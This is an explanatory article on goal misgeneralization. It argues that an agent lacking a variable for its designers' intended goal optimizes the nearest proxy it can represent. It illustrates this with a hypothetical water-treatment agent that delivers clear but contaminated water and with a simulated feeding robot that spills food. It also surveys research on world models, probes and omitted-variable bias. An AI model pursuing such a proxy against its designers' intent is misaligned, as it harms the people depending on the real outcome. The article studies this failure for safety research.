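# When an agent cannot represent its intended goal and optimizes the nearest proxy it can represent

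## World models, goals and the variables a goal needs

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that selects actions to bring about some outcome. Many agents use a world model, which is what they have learned about how their surroundings work, to predict the results of their actions. Every world model leaves things out, so designers may want an agent to affect a feature of the world that its model does not contain. The agent can still do well in training by aiming at another feature that its model does contain and that usually occurs with the missing one. The two features may occur together throughout training but not afterwards, and a capable agent will then work effectively towards something its designers never wanted.

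The intended variable is the feature that the designers want the agent to affect. A represented variable is one that the agent's world model distinguishes and that its predictions and choices can depend on. When the intended variable is not represented, the agent's goal tends to become the nearest represented proxy, which is the function of represented variables that best predicts the intended variable on the training data.

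### What a world model contains

Researchers apply the term "world model" to different things, from learned simulators to video generators. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines the term broadly as any learned representation of part of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that helps with understanding, prediction or decisions. Under this definition, a world model need not be complete. A model of the atmosphere, for example, needs to capture only what matters for forecasting the weather. Two world models may also describe the same environment at different levels of abstraction. A model's ontology is the set of objects and variables it uses to describe the world. For example, a chess program's ontology includes pieces and squares but not the wood or plastic they are made of.

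The standard formal setting is the partially observable Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state s, and the agent receives an observation o that may reveal only part of s. The agent then takes an action, and the next state depends on that action and on s. The agent has no direct access to s, only to the history h of its observations and actions. In many designs, it compresses h into a learned summary z = φ(h) and predicts how z will change. Zhu assumes no one-to-one correspondence between s and z, so two states that differ in a way people care about may produce the same summary.

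An observed variable, such as a thermometer reading, reaches the agent directly through its sensors. A latent variable is one that the agent infers. Most of what people think about is latent. The essay *The Pointers Problem* gives trees, rocks and cars as examples, and notes that even a perfect reasoner could not work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video of it. A good model usually contains many latent variables. A variable is missing only when the model neither receives nor infers it.

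The objective is the function that ranks outcomes. The training distribution is the set of situations the agent meets in training, with their frequencies. In the formal setting, the reward depends on the true state s, but the agent's choices can depend only on its history and its task. Designers can therefore reward an agent for changes in a variable that it cannot describe.

### The water-treatment agent

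Suppose a town wants an agent to run its water-treatment plant. The designers want it to remove a dissolved contaminant, so the contaminant's concentration is the intended variable. The agent controls the filters and the chemical doses, and its instruments report how cloudy the water is. Cloudiness comes from suspended particles, and in the training water the particles and the contaminant usually arrive and leave together. The designers grade the training runs with laboratory measurements that the agent's instruments don't report. The agent's world model ends up with a variable for cloudiness but none for the contaminant.

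In training, this agent delivers clear water, which is nearly always clean. Problems arise in a distinguishing situation, where pursuing the proxy and pursuing the intended variable call for different actions. For example, a faster filter setting might remove the particles but let the dissolved contaminant through, while a slower treatment would remove both.

### A planner and an objective

One simple picture of a goal-directed agent has two parts, a planner and an objective. The planner proposes candidate sequences of actions and uses the world model to simulate where each would lead. The objective gives each simulated outcome a number, and the agent carries out the candidate with the highest expected score. In the version that engineers call model predictive control, the agent executes only the first action of the winning plan, then takes in a new observation and plans again. If U is the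 objective and p a plan, the agent chooses the p that maximizes

E[ U(z) | h, p ],

the average value of U over the model states z that the world model predicts, given the history and the plan.

An agent's goal is limited by what U takes as its input. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, treats the goal as a utility function defined on the possible states within the agent's ontology. If two plans for the waterworks produce equally clear water but one leaves the contaminant behind, the world model predicts the same z for both, so they get the same score whatever function U is. A faster or more thorough search cannot separate them either, and will only find better ways of making water clear.

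The model does not need a separate entry for the intended variable if U can compute it from other variables. For example, if the model also contained acidity and colour, and these together with cloudiness always determined the contaminant level, U could compute that level. If they determined it only in the training water, U would track the contaminant for as long as that relationship held.

Designers might try to avoid the difficulty by defining the objective on the agent's inputs, which stay the same when its ontology changes. The theoretical agent AIXI does this by maximizing the values that arrive in a reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about changes in the environment, and any reward signal is only a proxy for them. Giving the water agent the laboratory results would supply useful evidence, but an objective defined on those results would still be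 about the reported numbers rather than the water itself.

A more serious objection is that many trained systems have no separate planner or explicit world model, so the picture may not describe any system people build. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) weakened this objection in *General agents contain world models* by proving that an agent competent at a wide enough set of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, whatever its architecture. In their method, they offer the agent either-or goals and record which option it pursues. Each choice is evidence about which option is more likely to succeed, and from enough choices one can estimate how likely the environment is to move from one state to another.

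The theorem guarantees less than its title might suggest. Let n be the number of sub-goals that the agent can achieve in sequence, and δ the largest proportion by which it falls short of the best possible success rate. The error in the estimate of a transition with probability P is then at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For n = 51, δ = 0.1 and P = 0.01, the bound is about 0.02, twice the probability itself, so even a model in which the transition never happens would satisfy it. An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not have learned a world model at all. Richens and colleagues proved the theorem only for fully observed environments and said they did not know what an agent would have to learn about latent variables. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) has since extended the result to partially observed environments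 and to less general agents. But the original theorem assumes that the agent is competent at goals defined on the environment's states. The water agent has never shown that it can achieve goals about the contaminant when cloudiness does not indicate contamination, so the theorem gives no reason to think that the agent has a variable for the contaminant.

### Can any intelligence have any goal?

Bostrom (2012) named the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. It holds that, with few exceptions, an agent could in principle have any final goal however intelligent it is, where intelligence means roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. A planner with a detachable objective seems to make the thesis obvious. Armstrong observes in *General Purpose Intelligence* that if programmers give an agent its utility function as a separate component, they could substitute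 any other function and leave the planning unchanged.

The substitute, however, has to take the same model's states as its input. The water agent's programmers could have it make water cloudier or hold cloudiness at a middle value, but they could not have it remove the contaminant without also changing the world model. Richens and colleagues say that an accurate world model can serve any well-defined objective, but this holds only if the objective is defined on states that the model contains.

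This is consistent with the orthogonality thesis, which concerns the whole space of possible agents. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* illustrates this with AIXI-tl, a computable variant of AIXI whose design limits its goals to functions of its sensory data. Reworking that design to pursue diamonds in the environment would be hard, but the thesis requires only that some possible agent pursue them. The strong form of the thesis adds that such an agent faces no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. A paperclip maker, for example, only has to estimate how many paperclips a policy would produce and search for a policy that produces many. The water agent cannot make the corresponding estimate for the contaminant, but some other possible agent of equal intelligence could.

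Proponents of the thesis allow for this limit but say little about it. Bostrom grants that an agent may "have" a motivation only if the motivation is functionally integrated with its decision processes. He adds in a note that giving an agent a chosen goal is not necessarily easy in practice just because it is logically possible. In his theoretical argument, Armstrong assumes measurable goals and sets aside the symbol grounding problem, the question of how a system's internal symbols come to refer to anything. He also suggests attaching an agent with goal G to an oracle, a superintelligence that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. The combination would pursue G with superhuman skill, but only if the oracle's answers mention the things G is about.

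Goals and intelligence can thus vary independently across possible agents, but the goals a particular agent can have depend on its ontology. A more capable agent will often have a richer ontology and so a wider range of possible goals. But its capability is evidence only that it represents the variables the capability required, and these may not include the contaminant.

### Two descriptions of the same failure

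One of two ways to describe what happened at the waterworks is that the designers have a goal about the contaminant and the agent has a different goal, about cloudiness. This description fits the terms in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, where Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) call the reward used to train an agent the intended objective, and the reward it appears to optimize in a new environment the behavioral objective. On this description, an agent that delivers clear but contaminated water has made no mistake in pursuing its own goal.

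On the other description, the agent does have a goal about the contaminant, but it cannot model the contaminant and uses cloudiness as a poor way to track it. Delivering clear but contaminated water is then an error. Human goals are often like this. *The Pointers Problem* stresses that people want others to be happy, not merely to seem happy. They also want this for people they will never meet. The page *ontology identification* describes an artificial case, in which an agent is built to maximize diamonds but all its hypotheses are classical models made of atoms. None of them directly represents the nuclear and quantum-mechanical universe the agent inhabits. Still, it seems common sense that an agent that really wanted diamonds would adapt to evidence of nuclear physics.

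Philosophers have argued over similar cases for decades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* starts from the idea that nobody can desire chocolate unless their mind represents chocolate in some way, which favours the description with two goals. It also reports a widely held view that two physically identical creatures can differ in what their mental states refer to, because reference depends partly on their surroundings and history. On that view, the water agent's goal might refer to the contaminant because of its training, even though nothing inside the agent represents the contaminant separately.

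Fred Dretske's example of ocean bacteria shows how hard it is to decide what a creature represents. These bacteria carry tiny magnets that draw them towards magnetic north, and so down into sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. A bar magnet held nearby will lead them upwards to their deaths. One can say that the magnets misrepresented where the oxygen-free water was, or equally that they correctly indicated the local magnetic field. Dretske concluded that this was not an unambiguous error, and proposed that a creature represents a distant feature, such as oxygen-free water, only if it can learn new ways to detect it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later dropped this as a condition for having content, but kept it for the kind of content that can explain behaviour.

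Dretske's condition suggests a test for machines. Suppose engineers give the water agent a contaminant sensor, and its world model grows to include the new variable. If the agent keeps seeking clear water, that supports describing it as having had a different goal all along. If it starts acting on the contaminant without further training on its objective, that supports the description in which its goal referred to the contaminant from the start. The result would not be quite decisive, because an agent that changes its ontology needs some rule for translating its goal, and de Blanc shows that the old goal may not be defined in the new terms. For example, an agent that regulates temperature through the movement of atoms has no obvious way to score states in a quantum model without atoms. The discussion that follows tests both descriptions.

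### Three tests of "represented"

Whether an agent is missing a variable depends on what counts as representing it, and fields disagree about this. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) reviewed how philosophy, neuroscience and computer science use the term "representation". They distinguished between internal states that merely carry information, states that hold it in a usable form, and states that the system actually uses. An agent may represent a variable by one of these three standards but not by another.

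The read-out test checks whether an observer can recover the variable from the agent's internal states. Researchers usually use a probe, a small model trained to predict the variable from those states. If the probe predicts well, they say that the network has learned information relevant to the variable, but *Probing Classifiers* (2021) points out that the score also depends on the choice of probe and its training data. A powerful enough probe can extract an object's identity from the signals that leave the retina, long before the brain has put that information into a convenient form, which is why many researchers allow only linear probes. A probe trained on water samples in which cloudiness and the contaminant occur together may seem to detect the contaminant when it is only detecting cloudiness.

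The choice test checks whether the variable affects what the agent does. Experimenters alter the internal state that seems to encode the variable and see whether the agent acts as though the variable itself had changed. Baker and colleagues note that information can be relevant to a system's goals and easy to decode, yet have no effect on its behaviour. According to *Representation in large language models* (2025), the philosopher Harding holds that a system represents information only if it uses that information in performing the task at hand. Passing the choice test is strong evidence that the agent represents the variable. Failure is harder to interpret, because the world model might contain the contaminant level and predict it accurately while the objective gives it no weight.

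The transfer test examines how a model learns from new data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, propose fitting a pre-trained model to many small data sets in which the right answer depends only on some postulated state, and then examining how it extrapolates. If that state guides its learning, the model will give matching answers to inputs that share the state and usually different answers to inputs that do not. One could train the water agent on a handful of samples, labelled by a new rule that depends only on the contaminant, and see whether it extends the rule by contaminant or by cloudiness. This test is useful because several variables may be readable from the same internal states, and a standard probe, as Vafa and colleagues observe, cannot show which of them the model is using.

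For an agent that plans, the read-out test alone is too weak. If an outside probe can recover the contaminant level from the agent's internal state but the agent's predictions and scoring don't use it, the agent will make the same choices as if it didn't encode the level at all.

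## How a trained model comes to lack a variable

The water agent has no variable for the contaminant because none of its instruments responds to it. A model can also fail to represent or use an intended variable in three other ways. It may receive information about the variable but merge that information with information about other variables, it may encode the variable but never use it, or the variable may correspond to nothing in the world. These cases need different remedies. A contaminant sensor would help the water agent, but not a model that already receives the same information and discards it.

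### Variables that no sensor picks up, and variables that do not exist

A model can infer a variable that its sensors never measure if something in its history of observations and actions depends on that variable. If nothing in the water agent's history depends on the contaminant level, more training will not help it infer that level.

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) describes a small example called ForkWorld. An agent walks along a corridor to a fork, where it must go up or down to reach a goal it knows. The controls work normally in one version of the world, but "up" and "down" are swapped in the other. The agent does not know which version it is in, and it can't find out in the corridor because the horizontal controls work the same way in both.

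After training several agents, the researchers used a probe to try to read the version from their internal states. On an agent's first arrival at the fork, the probe was right 48% of the time, no better than guessing. After an agent with memory had tried one arm and come back, the probe was right at least 97% of the time. For an agent without memory, it was still right only 50% of the time. The variable was missing at first because no observation yet depended on it, and one informative action was enough to supply it. The water agent could gain its missing variable in a similar way only if one of its actions made the contaminant visible to its instruments, such as adding a chemical that turns the contaminant cloudy.

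A model can also lack a variable because the variable corresponds to nothing in the world. Many eighteenth-century chemists thought a burning candle released a substance called phlogiston until the surrounding air could absorb no more. Suppose they had built an agent to keep a room free of phlogiston. A perfect world model would have contained oxygen and carbon dioxide but no phlogiston, and no sensor or extra data could have changed that. The chemists might have accepted plenty of oxygen as what they had really wanted, but they would have had to decide this themselves. An agent that replaces its own ontology faces a related problem. De Blanc's approach is to map each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one.

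### Orbits and board games

Merging is easier to study, because researchers can train a network on data from a world they fully understand and check which of that world's variables it has learned. Vafa and colleagues did this with the transfer test described earlier, which they call an inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to generalize from limited data in some ways rather than others.

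The probe compares a trained network with a postulated world model that assigns a state φ(x) to every input x. In the simplest version, the experimenters label each state 0 or 1 at random, so that inputs in the same state always share a label. They train the network further on a small set D of labelled inputs, which gives a predictor m_D, and look at its answers to pairs of new inputs x and x′. They repeat this for many random labellings and compute two measures:

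respecting state = P( m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′) )

distinguishing state = 1 − P( m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) ).

Both measures are necessary, because a network that gives every input the same answer treats inputs with the same state alike but can't distinguish different states. Vafa and colleagues rescale the measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model. A network that has merged two states tends to score badly on distinguishing them.

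In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and recorded the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² (the share of variation that the predictions account for) above 0.9999. In Newton's mechanics, the next position follows from the masses and from the relative positions and velocities. To apply a version of the probe for continuous states, they trained the network further on small data sets whose answers were simple functions of these quantities. The network often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in similar states.

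They also trained the network to output the gravitational force on a planet, which Newton's law makes proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. They used symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law implied by the network's answers. Five random samples of solar systems gave five different laws, all wrong. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. When they repeated this with a predictor that received the true state, they recovered Newton's law every time. They concluded that the network had learned a collection of local rules of thumb. The implied law was also wrong for a simpler set of two-body systems.

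Vafa and colleagues ran the same kind of test on five types of network in two discrete worlds. The networks were two older recurrent designs, a transformer and two recent state-space models. The first world, the lattice, was a short line of positions along which a token moves left, moves right or stays put. With five positions, every network's top prediction was always a legal move, yet the transformer scored only 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it. The best network, one of the recurrent designs, scored 0.78 and 0.92. Scores fell as the line grew longer.

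The second world was Othello, a game in which two players place pieces on an eight-by-eight board. The networks were given only lists of moves, and their top predictions were legal at least about 90% of the time. Their scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.70 for respecting the board and from 0.61 to 0.80 for distinguishing boards. All five types of network scored lower on distinguishing boards after training on games than untrained copies did. An untrained network can score well on this measure by giving erratic answers, so the comparison is weaker evidence against the trained networks than it appears. But the trained transformer was also no better than the untrained one at respecting the board.

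The networks tended to treat different Othello boards alike when the boards allowed the same next moves. Predicting a legal move does not require telling such boards apart. Vafa and colleagues compared pairs of different boards that had the same legal moves with pairs that did not. All five types of network gave more similar answers to the two boards in a pair when their legal moves matched, and the difference was statistically significant for every type. When the researchers trained a network to output the whole board, it often got the board wrong but still produced one with the right set of legal moves.

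Two boards that allow the same moves now may allow different ones later, so a network that merges them but keeps predicting legal moves must be able to recover much of the difference, for instance by going back over the list of moves. But the network seems to lack a tendency to use the board when it learns something new. In tests on new tasks that depended on the board, such as judging which player had more pieces, networks that scored better on the probe also learned the task better. This matters for goals because designers usually teach a goal through a limited number of rewards or examples.

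The probe can only test states that the experimenters postulate. It can show that a network doesn't organize its learning around the Othello board, but the researchers had to guess that the network might organize it around legal moves instead.

### What made Newtonian forces appear

The orbit result could mean that a general-purpose network will not learn forces however it is trained, or that something about this particular training prevented it from learning them. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause by changing the training one step at a time.

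Liu and colleagues first found a problem with the inputs. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate symbol, much as a language model treats words. The network therefore had to learn from the data that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001, and it learned this geometry only partly. A linear probe recovered the coordinates from the network's representations of the bins with an R² of about 0.86, and positions that formed a circle in space came out as four blurred clouds. Without accurate positions, a network cannot accurately compute distances or the forces that depend on them.

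More data would have improved the learned map only slowly. In experiments on simple waves, the map's error scaled roughly as V^1.33/D^1.15, where V is the number of bins and D is the number of training tokens. A network with ten times as many bins would therefore need about 14 times as much data to learn an equally good map. Using fewer bins helped much more than enlarging the network.

The second change was to drop the bins and give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had found that this worked worse. Liu and colleagues traced this to small errors that built up as the network fed its own predictions back in, sometimes sending the predicted planet into the sun. They added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to recover from errors. The version with ordinary numbers then predicted better than the version with bins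 at every amount of data they tried.

Even with both repairs, a network given the previous 100 positions learned the geometry of ellipses, as Johannes Kepler had before Newton, rather than Newton's forces. A linear probe recovered the size and orientation of the orbit with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with an R² of only about 0.9. The third change gave the network only two positions at a time. The R² for the force then rose to about 0.999, and the R² for the ellipse fell to about 0.9. Two positions are enough to work out how a planet is moving, but they make it hard to fit a whole ellipse.

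So the original failure had at least two causes. The input format hid the geometry, and the task did not require forces. A network that sees a long stretch of an orbit can predict the rest by continuing the curve. Continuing the curve was also the better method for the task, since networks that saw more positions made smaller prediction errors. Liu and colleagues got the network to represent forces by showing it only two positions, too few for it to continue the curve, but this made its predictions less accurate. They chose two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's law. Designers who don't know what their model is missing would find it hard to choose such a restriction.

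The reply does not fully answer the original finding, because it uses a different test. Liu and colleagues showed that a probe can recover the force from the network's internal states, but they did not show that the network would correctly extend a new rule about forces, which is what Vafa and colleagues had tested. The planets in the reply also all orbited the same sun, so the force depended only on position and the network never had to infer a mass.

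The network given 100 positions may encode a variable, the force, without using it. The force could be partly read from the network's internal states, but the network seems to have made its predictions from the ellipse. This is a conjecture, because nobody altered the encoded force to see whether the predictions changed. Since the force here is a function of position, which the network receives directly, a probe might recover much of it from any network that tracks the planet's position.

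### Does competence force the variable in?

These networks only had to predict the next step in a sequence. An agent that must act well in many different situations can ignore less. If it performs well whenever the cloudiness doesn't reflect the contaminant level, it seems it must be tracking the contaminant. Several theorems make this argument precise.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, consider an agent that makes a decision to maximize a utility U in an environment of causally linked variables. The environment can change through local interventions, which alter a variable by a fixed rule, such as setting it to a particular value or adding a constant, regardless of the other variables' values. If the agent decides optimally under all such interventions and all random mixtures of them, one can reconstruct from its decisions alone the causal graph and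 joint probabilities of all the variables that influence U, directly or through other variables. If the agent falls short of the best expected utility by at most δ, the reconstruction is approximate. Its errors grow in proportion to δ when δ is small, and it may miss weak causal links.

The theorem assumes that the best decision depends on the environment. It also assumes that the agent's decision does not change the environmental variables that influence U, so it does not cover a water plant. Yamin and colleagues report that Ceriscioli and Mohan removed this restriction in 2025. Finally, the theorem assumes that the agent knows which intervention has taken place. Richens and Everitt argue that knowing this only makes the agent's task easier, so any knowledge the agent needs here it would also need if it had to discover the change itself.

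Finally, the theorem holds for almost all environments, but it has exceptions. In one, a variable changes how widely an outcome varies but not its average. An agent that maximizes expected utility can ignore this variable, because the variable never affects which decision is best.

The theorem of Richens and colleagues, described earlier, varies the goals and keeps the environment fixed. Besides full observation, it assumes that the environment has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, with at least two actions and transition probabilities that do not change over time. It also assumes that the agent follows a deterministic policy.

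Pursuing many goals in one environment requires less knowledge than adapting to many environments. Suppose that the particle level in the water affects the contaminant level at any given moment. An agent could plan perfectly well by learning how the two levels change together after each action, without learning which influences the other. It would need to know which influences the other if someone altered one of the levels directly.

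Yamin and colleagues removed the assumption that the agent knows what has changed. Their agent faces several possible environments that look alike and must work out from experience which one it is in. Suppose two of these environments require different actions at the same observed state, as the two versions of ForkWorld do at the fork. If an agent is near-optimal in both, meaning that it loses less than ½ργ^T·g in value, its memory on reaching that state must differ, on average, between the two environments. Here ρ is the least probability that a near-optimal agent reaches the state, γ is the discount factor for later rewards, T is the latest time at which the agent arrives, and g is the value it loses by choosing wrongly there.

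In ForkWorld, the agent without memory reached its goal in only 19% of trials, although always going up would have succeeded half the time. Contradictory lessons about the fork seem to have kept it from settling on either arm. The agents that had to infer the version from memory succeeded in 75% to 88% of trials. But under the theorem, an agent need not distinguish between two environments that require the same actions. Yamin and colleagues call such environments control-equivalent, and an agent can treat them as one without performing worse.

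Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proved a similar result for agents that do well only on average. Each test is a bet on what the agent will observe after a given sequence of actions. Suppose two histories end in the same observation but call for opposite bets, each of which wins with probability at least ½ + γ (γ is now a margin of confidence). An agent whose memory is the same after both histories must bet wrongly after at least one of them some of the time. If q is the share of randomly drawn cases in which the memory merges such a pair and the test separates them, then

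average regret ≥ q · 2γ / (1 + 2γ),

where regret is the proportion by which the agent falls short of the best possible success rate. For γ = 0.25 and q = 0.3, the agent loses at least 10%. If the tests never separate the two histories, q is zero and so is the guaranteed loss.

The theorems therefore cover different variables:

| Result | What the agent must do well | What it must then represent |
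|---|---|---|
| Richens and Everitt | One decision task under all local interventions | Variables that influence the utility |
| Richens and colleagues | Long sequences of goals about fully observed states | How actions change those states, except for some rare transitions |
| Yamin and colleagues | Several goals in environments that look alike | Differences between environments that call for incompatible actions |
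| Nayebi | Bets on future observations | Differences between histories that reverse a confident bet |

### Competence at the proxy

In every row, what the agent must represent depends on what it must do well. An agent that is competent at a proxy might therefore need to model only what affects the proxy. The water agent is an example. Suppose that U in Richens and Everitt's theorem is the clarity of the water, which depends on variables such as rainfall, the particles and the state of the filters. The contaminant does not influence clarity, even if its level rises and falls with that of the particles because the same rain washes both in. The theorem then gives no reason to expect the agent to have a variable for the contaminant, however well it keeps the water clear.

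Now let U be the laboratory's measurement of the contaminant. The contaminant influences U, so the theorem covers it, but only for an agent that does well when someone doubles the contaminant without changing the particles, and the water agent would not do well in that case.

The extension to partially observed environments does not avoid this problem, even though it guarantees knowledge of states that the agent cannot see. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* explains that the goals in the proof refer to the true states. An agent can achieve such a goal without being aware that it has, and it must know the hidden probabilities to choose between two such goals. If the goals referred only to observations, such as "keep the reading on the cloudiness meter low", an agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying environment.

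The objection is right about these theorems, but it is weaker against agents with many tasks. The contaminant makes people ill, corrodes pipes and leads to fines. An agent that also had to predict hospital admissions and plan repairs would have to track something close to the contaminant level to do those jobs well. The more varied an agent's tasks, the fewer variables are irrelevant to all of them. But the agent needs each variable only as precisely as its tasks require. If every task depends only on whether the contaminant is above a legal limit, the agent can treat all levels below the limit as the same.

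Training may also fail to produce a variable that the task requires. The theorems show that an agent cannot perform well without the variable, but not that training will yield an agent that performs well. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent cannot learn a causal model if its training data do not determine one, even when the model would earn it more reward. Rewarding the water agent for laboratory results gives it a reason to track the contaminant without giving it a way to do so.

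### Do different learners find the same variables?

The natural abstraction hypothesis, which the researcher John Wentworth has developed, is another reason to expect a capable model to contain the variables people care about. According to the hypothesis, very different learners in the same environment will tend to arrive at the same variables, because the environment makes some summaries much more useful than others. If so, an agent might represent the intended variable even though nobody tested it on that variable.

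Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved a version of this for two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between the parts with latent variables of their own. A latent variable Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once Λ is known, X₁ and X₂ carry no further information about each other.
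- Redundancy: either X₁ or X₂ alone is enough to determine Λ.

The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is approximately natural. It can be measured in any sizeable region, and given the temperature, the detailed motions in two distant regions are nearly independent.

If Alice's latent variable is natural, then it is a function of any latent variables Bob might use that also explain the whole connection between X₁ and X₂. Everything the two parts have in common must pass through Bob's latent variables. This includes the value of Alice's variable, since either part reveals it, so Bob's latent variables must determine it. The redundancy condition, that X₁ and X₂ each determine Alice's variable, is also necessary for this guarantee, because Bob could use either one as his latent variable.

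The result still holds approximately when its conditions are only approximately met. Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin of unknown bias tossed in two batches of 1,000. Both batches will usually have the same majority, heads or tails, so the majority is nearly redundant, with an error of 0.058 bits. The theorem then implies that the bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

This gives some hope that the agent will have the intended variable, but that depends on what both agents observe. In a well-mixed tank, the contaminant's concentration is approximately natural with respect to chemical samples from opposite ends, so two chemists who analysed them would both need a variable that determines it. The water agent never receives such samples. Its cloudiness readings have the amount of suspended matter in common, so that is the variable the theorem leads us to expect. Wentworth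 and Lorell also note that natural latents do not always exist. Even when one does, the theorem guarantees only that Bob's variables determine it. He may have no separate variable for it, in which case a goal could refer to it only through a possibly complicated function of his variables.

The wider evidence for convergence is suggestive. Wentworth and Lorell point out that children learn new words from a handful of examples, which would be hard unless they already divided up the world much as adults do. They also cite human concepts apparently found inside neural networks, and work by Huh and colleagues (2024), who proposed that different networks are converging on a shared representation of reality. Nayebi lists similarities between artificial networks and brain areas for vision, hearing, movement and language, and gives a possible explanation. If two agents do almost perfectly on the same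 tests, and neither keeps any distinction the tests do not require, then their memories must contain exactly the same distinctions. This explanation gives designers little reassurance, because agents that converge for this reason have also dropped everything the tests left out.

The Othello networks may be an example. All five types tended to group boards by their legal moves. These different learners converged on a variable that suited their training task rather than on the board a human player would have in mind.

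The orbit experiments are harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues used similar networks and the same kind of data and got two different sets of variables, depending on how much of the past each network could see. The hypothesis arguably survives this apparent counterexample. Either half of a recorded orbit is enough to determine the orbit's shape and the planet's timing, and once both are known, neither half gives any further information about the other. The shape and timing therefore meet the conditions for a natural latent. The network that saw 100 positions had arguably found part of this latent, while the network that saw two could not observe enough of the orbit to do so. On this reading, the hypothesis predicted that the network would learn ellipses, but the experimenters wanted it to learn forces.

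All of these networks were tiny by the standards of late 2026, and they learned from a single kind of data. Large language models learn from text in which people constantly mention the things they care about, so fewer human concepts should be missing from them altogether. But a model can have a concept of a variable without being able to estimate its current value. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) divides the work of a latent world model into inferring the present state from observations and predicting how that state will change. A language model running the waterworks might have learned a lot about the contaminant and how it behaves, and still have no way to infer how much of it is in the water today.

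## The nearest represented proxy, defined and computed

An agent that cannot measure the contaminant may still guess its level from the water's cloudiness, so feedback about the contaminant teaches the agent to value clear water. How strongly the agent values clear water depends on how well cloudiness predicted the contaminant in training, which makes it possible to calculate the agent's final goal.

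Let V be the intended variable and Z the state of the agent's world model, which includes every variable the agent represents. The nearest represented proxy is the function

N(z) = E[ V | Z = z ],

where the average runs over the training distribution. In other words, N(z) is the mean value that V had in training when the world model was in state z. If the represented variables fully determine V, then N equals V and there is no substitution.

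N predicts V better than any other function of the represented variables, if the measure of error is the mean square. For any function f,

E[ (V − f(Z))² ] = E[ (V − N(Z))² ] + E[ (N(Z) − f(Z))² ].

The first term on the right is the error that remains however well the agent uses what it represents. The second is zero only if f agrees with N throughout training. Given enough data and a flexible enough function, a learner that fits V by least squares will therefore learn N.

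"Nearest" here means best at predicting V in training, not closest in meaning. Suppose the water agent also represents how salty the water is. If saltiness varied independently of everything else in training, it plays no part in N, even though salt is dissolved, like the contaminant, and so seems a more natural substitute than cloudiness. But if the contaminant came from a factory that closed on Sundays, the day of the week could be part of the proxy.

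### Cloudiness and the omitted contaminant

Let X be cloudiness and V the contaminant level, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in training, and let their correlation be 0.9. The best linear predictor of V from X is 0.9X, because its slope is the covariance of X and V (0.9) divided by the variance of X (1). It leaves 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the variance in V unexplained. If X and V are jointly normal, no other function of X predicts V better, so N is 0.9X. When the water is two standard deviations cloudier than average, the agent's best estimate is that the contaminant level is 1.8 standard deviations above average.

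Designers often care about the proxy for its own sake too. Suppose that people dislike cloudy water even when it is safe, so the feedback F penalizes cloudiness with weight 1 and the contaminant with weight 2:

F = X + 2V.

A learner with both variables would recover the weights 1 and 2. To see what a learner with only X would do, write V = 0.9X + u, where u is the part of the contaminant level that is uncorrelated with cloudiness. Substituting this gives

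F = X + 2(0.9X + u) = 2.8X + 2u.

Since u is uncorrelated with X, a least-squares fit treats 2u as noise and gives cloudiness a weight of 2.8. In general, if the true weights are b₁ on X and b₂ on V, and d is the slope from predicting V with X, the learner gives X the weight b₁ + b₂d. Econometricians call b₂d the omitted-variable bias, as *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) explains. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician David Cox named the formula after a 1938 paper by Cochran, and a special case appeared in Fisher's work in 1925.

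The bias disappears only if the designers don't care about V or if X does not predict V. The bias can also make the learner too lenient about X. If the training correlation had been −0.5, the learner would have given cloudiness no weight, and at −0.9 it would have rewarded cloudiness with a weight of 0.8.

A good fit does not rule out a large bias. In the original example, the feedback has a variance of 8.6, and cloudiness alone accounts for 2.8² = 7.84 of it, or 91%. An engineer who checked the learned penalty against new samples from the same water would find that it worked well. The penalty of 2.8 becomes misleading when cloudiness is no longer correlated with the contaminant, and the agent's own efforts to clear the water may cause this.

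Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found a similar result in a neural network, to which the linear formula does not strictly apply. For a simulated robot that feeds a patient with a spoon, they trained a reward model, a network that predicts how good an outcome is, on comparisons between pairs of attempts. The comparisons took spilled food into account, but in one version the reward model could not observe the food. It put too much weight on part of the distance between spoon and mouth, and some weight on a joint angle and two components of the robot's action that had no bearing on the true reward. A robot trained on this reward model brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded in 4% of trials. With a reward model that could observe the food, the success rate was 97%.

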